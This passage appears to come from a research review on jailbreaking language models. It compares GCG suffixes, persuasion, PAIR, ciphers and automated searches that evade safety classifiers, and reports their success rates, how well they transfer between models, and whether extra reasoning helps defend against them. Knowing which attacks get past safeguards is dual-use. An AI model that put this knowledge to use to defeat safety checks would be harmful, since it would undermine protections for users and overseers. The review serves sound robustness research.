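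Both this study and the one by Liu and Lin tested Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B. GCG worked less well on larger models in the family, while psychological manipulation worked about equally well at every size. This suggests that safety training on larger models protects better against gibberish than against fluent pressure. But the manipulation was a much stronger attack, since it adapted to each model over a whole conversation while GCG had a suffix of only ten tokens. A strong attack can easily succeed on larger models even if they have become better at resisting weaker ones.

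### Weak search or real robustness

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much steeper fall in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that larger models are more robust, but the three models come from different developers and had different safety training.

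Tan and colleagues also ran a short search, trying 20,000 candidates (200 rounds of 100), whereas a typical GCG run tries 256,000. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the computation an attacker uses, so a longer search would probably have done better on all three models. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Checking for refusal phrases gave 93.3% on the Qwen model instead of 62.6%, and it did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely uses those phrases in its reasoning.

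*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design new search methods, starting from more than 30 existing ones. The tests included GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With the same amount of computation, the best new method got 80% of 40 harmful requests past the model, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. Testing with only the older methods would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

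The agents also developed methods on 7B models that worked on a 70B model trained to resist instructions hidden in documents. The best new method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. The suffixes in these two tests had to change a classifier's verdict or make a model print one particular word, so neither test is a jailbreak of a chat model. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a low GCG score as proof that a large model is no longer vulnerable to gibberish suffixes.

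### More time to reason

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In one set of experiments, they gave the models arithmetic problems and a passage to ignore, in which an attacker tried to make them give a wrong answer such as 42. One attack filled the passage with soft tokens, optimised vectors that need not match any token in the vocabulary. These are arguably even further from natural text than a GCG suffix. The attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases almost never succeeded, even though the researchers had not trained the models against them.

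Reasoning did not reliably help when another language model kept rephrasing harmful requests. The attacking model often found a wording for which it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Reasoning did help against a similar attack on the arithmetic problems, where the rule was clear. Its success may therefore depend on how clear the rule is, rather than on whether the attack uses gibberish or fluent text. Running a suffix search on the same harmful requests would help to test this.

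Reasoning also makes GCG harder to run. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) explains that a model may reason for over 1,000 tokens before answering, which makes it infeasible to search for a suffix that produces a harmful answer. The paper therefore used GCG to target the first words of the reasoning, which leaves the model many more tokens in which it can still decide to refuse. PAIR received feedback on the final answer, so it could optimise for a harmful answer directly. A lower score for GCG than for PAIR on such a model could easily come from this difference in targets.

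Sachdeva and colleagues tried a reasoning prompt against both kinds of attack, instructing the model to break a request into parts, identify the intent, and refuse if it was malicious. On Llama 3.1 8B, this stopped every GCG attack and cut the success rate of their contrast attack from 54–76% to 0–8%. But the prompt also included a rule for when to refuse, so general caution could explain part of the effect, as with the instruction against persuasion that Zeng and colleagues tested.

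*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped small open models resist hidden instructions but made them less robust when attackers could see the reasoning.

### Transfer to other models

GCG needs access to a model's internals, as Robey (2024) points out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes the PAIR study. An attacker using GCG against a closed model must therefore search for a suffix on an open one and hope it transfers. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GCG suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 but never on GPT-4, while persuasive prompts worked well on both.

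The persuasive prompts had more attempts per request, which accounts for some of the gap. PAIR is even harder to compare because it usually attacks the target directly. Robey reports that PAIR takes an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak, so an attacker can run it again on each new model. PAIR's higher success on closed models doesn't show that its prompts transfer better.

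Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what makes a jailbreak transfer. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity of the models is

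$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar pairs, how well it predicted success varied.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Existing jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, and so did new suffixes from GCG. This is some evidence that suffixes don't exploit quirks unique to one model's weights, although similar models might share quirks.

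The paper concludes that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not just gaps in safety training. There may be more than one such flaw, because the main analysis pools persuasion, encodings and ready-made GCG suffixes, which could each transfer between similar models for a different reason. Training the imitator on a third model's answers would also have helped to check whether transfer improves because of similarity to the target or because of the extra training.

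Gibberish still transfers to some commercial models. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes from three open models and used it to generate new ones. The new suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, both of which are old models. A request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. With 100 suffixes per request, for example, a 45% success rate would require each suffix to work only 0.6% of the time, assuming they succeed independently. The contrast attack from Sachdeva and colleagues succeeded on 74% of similar requests to GPT-4o with at most two versions of each prompt. The studies used different samples of requests and did not judge success by a common standard, but fluent text appears to need far fewer attempts on this model.

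### What testers use against deployed models

The 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* are a better guide to what skilled attackers now use. Most came from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme or from expert testing organisations. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, and only two are machine-optimised strings, one of which is GCG.

These counts do not measure how common each weakness is. Testers submit attacks that get past the safeguards, and a cipher helps hide a request from the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testers outside the company also cannot run GCG directly on Claude because they don't have its weights. The 19 ciphers may all exploit the same gap in training, while a single entry for GCG covers a huge number of possible suffixes.

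The study also measured how well the attacks evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts and three Claude models. The table shows the most successful attacks and the share of accuracy the model lost on harmless test questions.

| Attack | Prompts not blocked | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a string from an automated search | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
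| Request inside a fictional official exercise | 84% on two models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |

Most of the other attacks rarely got through. The automated search did best because it optimised strings against the classifiers themselves, whereas the GCG suffixes came from an existing dataset. Here too, the search matters as much as the kind of text. A string that got past the classifiers did not necessarily overcome the model's own refusal, so these successes are weak evidence about whether gibberish still jailbreaks the models behind the classifiers.

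### What a jailbreak costs in capability

More capable models lose less accuracy under attack. The average loss across the 28 jailbreaks was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. These figures use the best result from ten ways of asking each question, so a casual attacker would probably see a larger loss. In an early test on a longer task that required the model to act on its own, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%.

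The loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 for role-play and hidden instructions, then stayed below 10%. For ciphers it shrank more gradually, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. This fits mismatched generalization, but the study did not test whether the models would refuse harmful questions in the same ciphers.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also tested whether more improbable prompts, as measured by perplexity, reduce accuracy more. Attacks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. When length was controlled for, perplexity had almost no relationship with the loss of accuracy (0.13, which could easily be chance with 28 attacks). If improbable text took a model outside the region where it works properly, higher perplexity should have led to worse answers.
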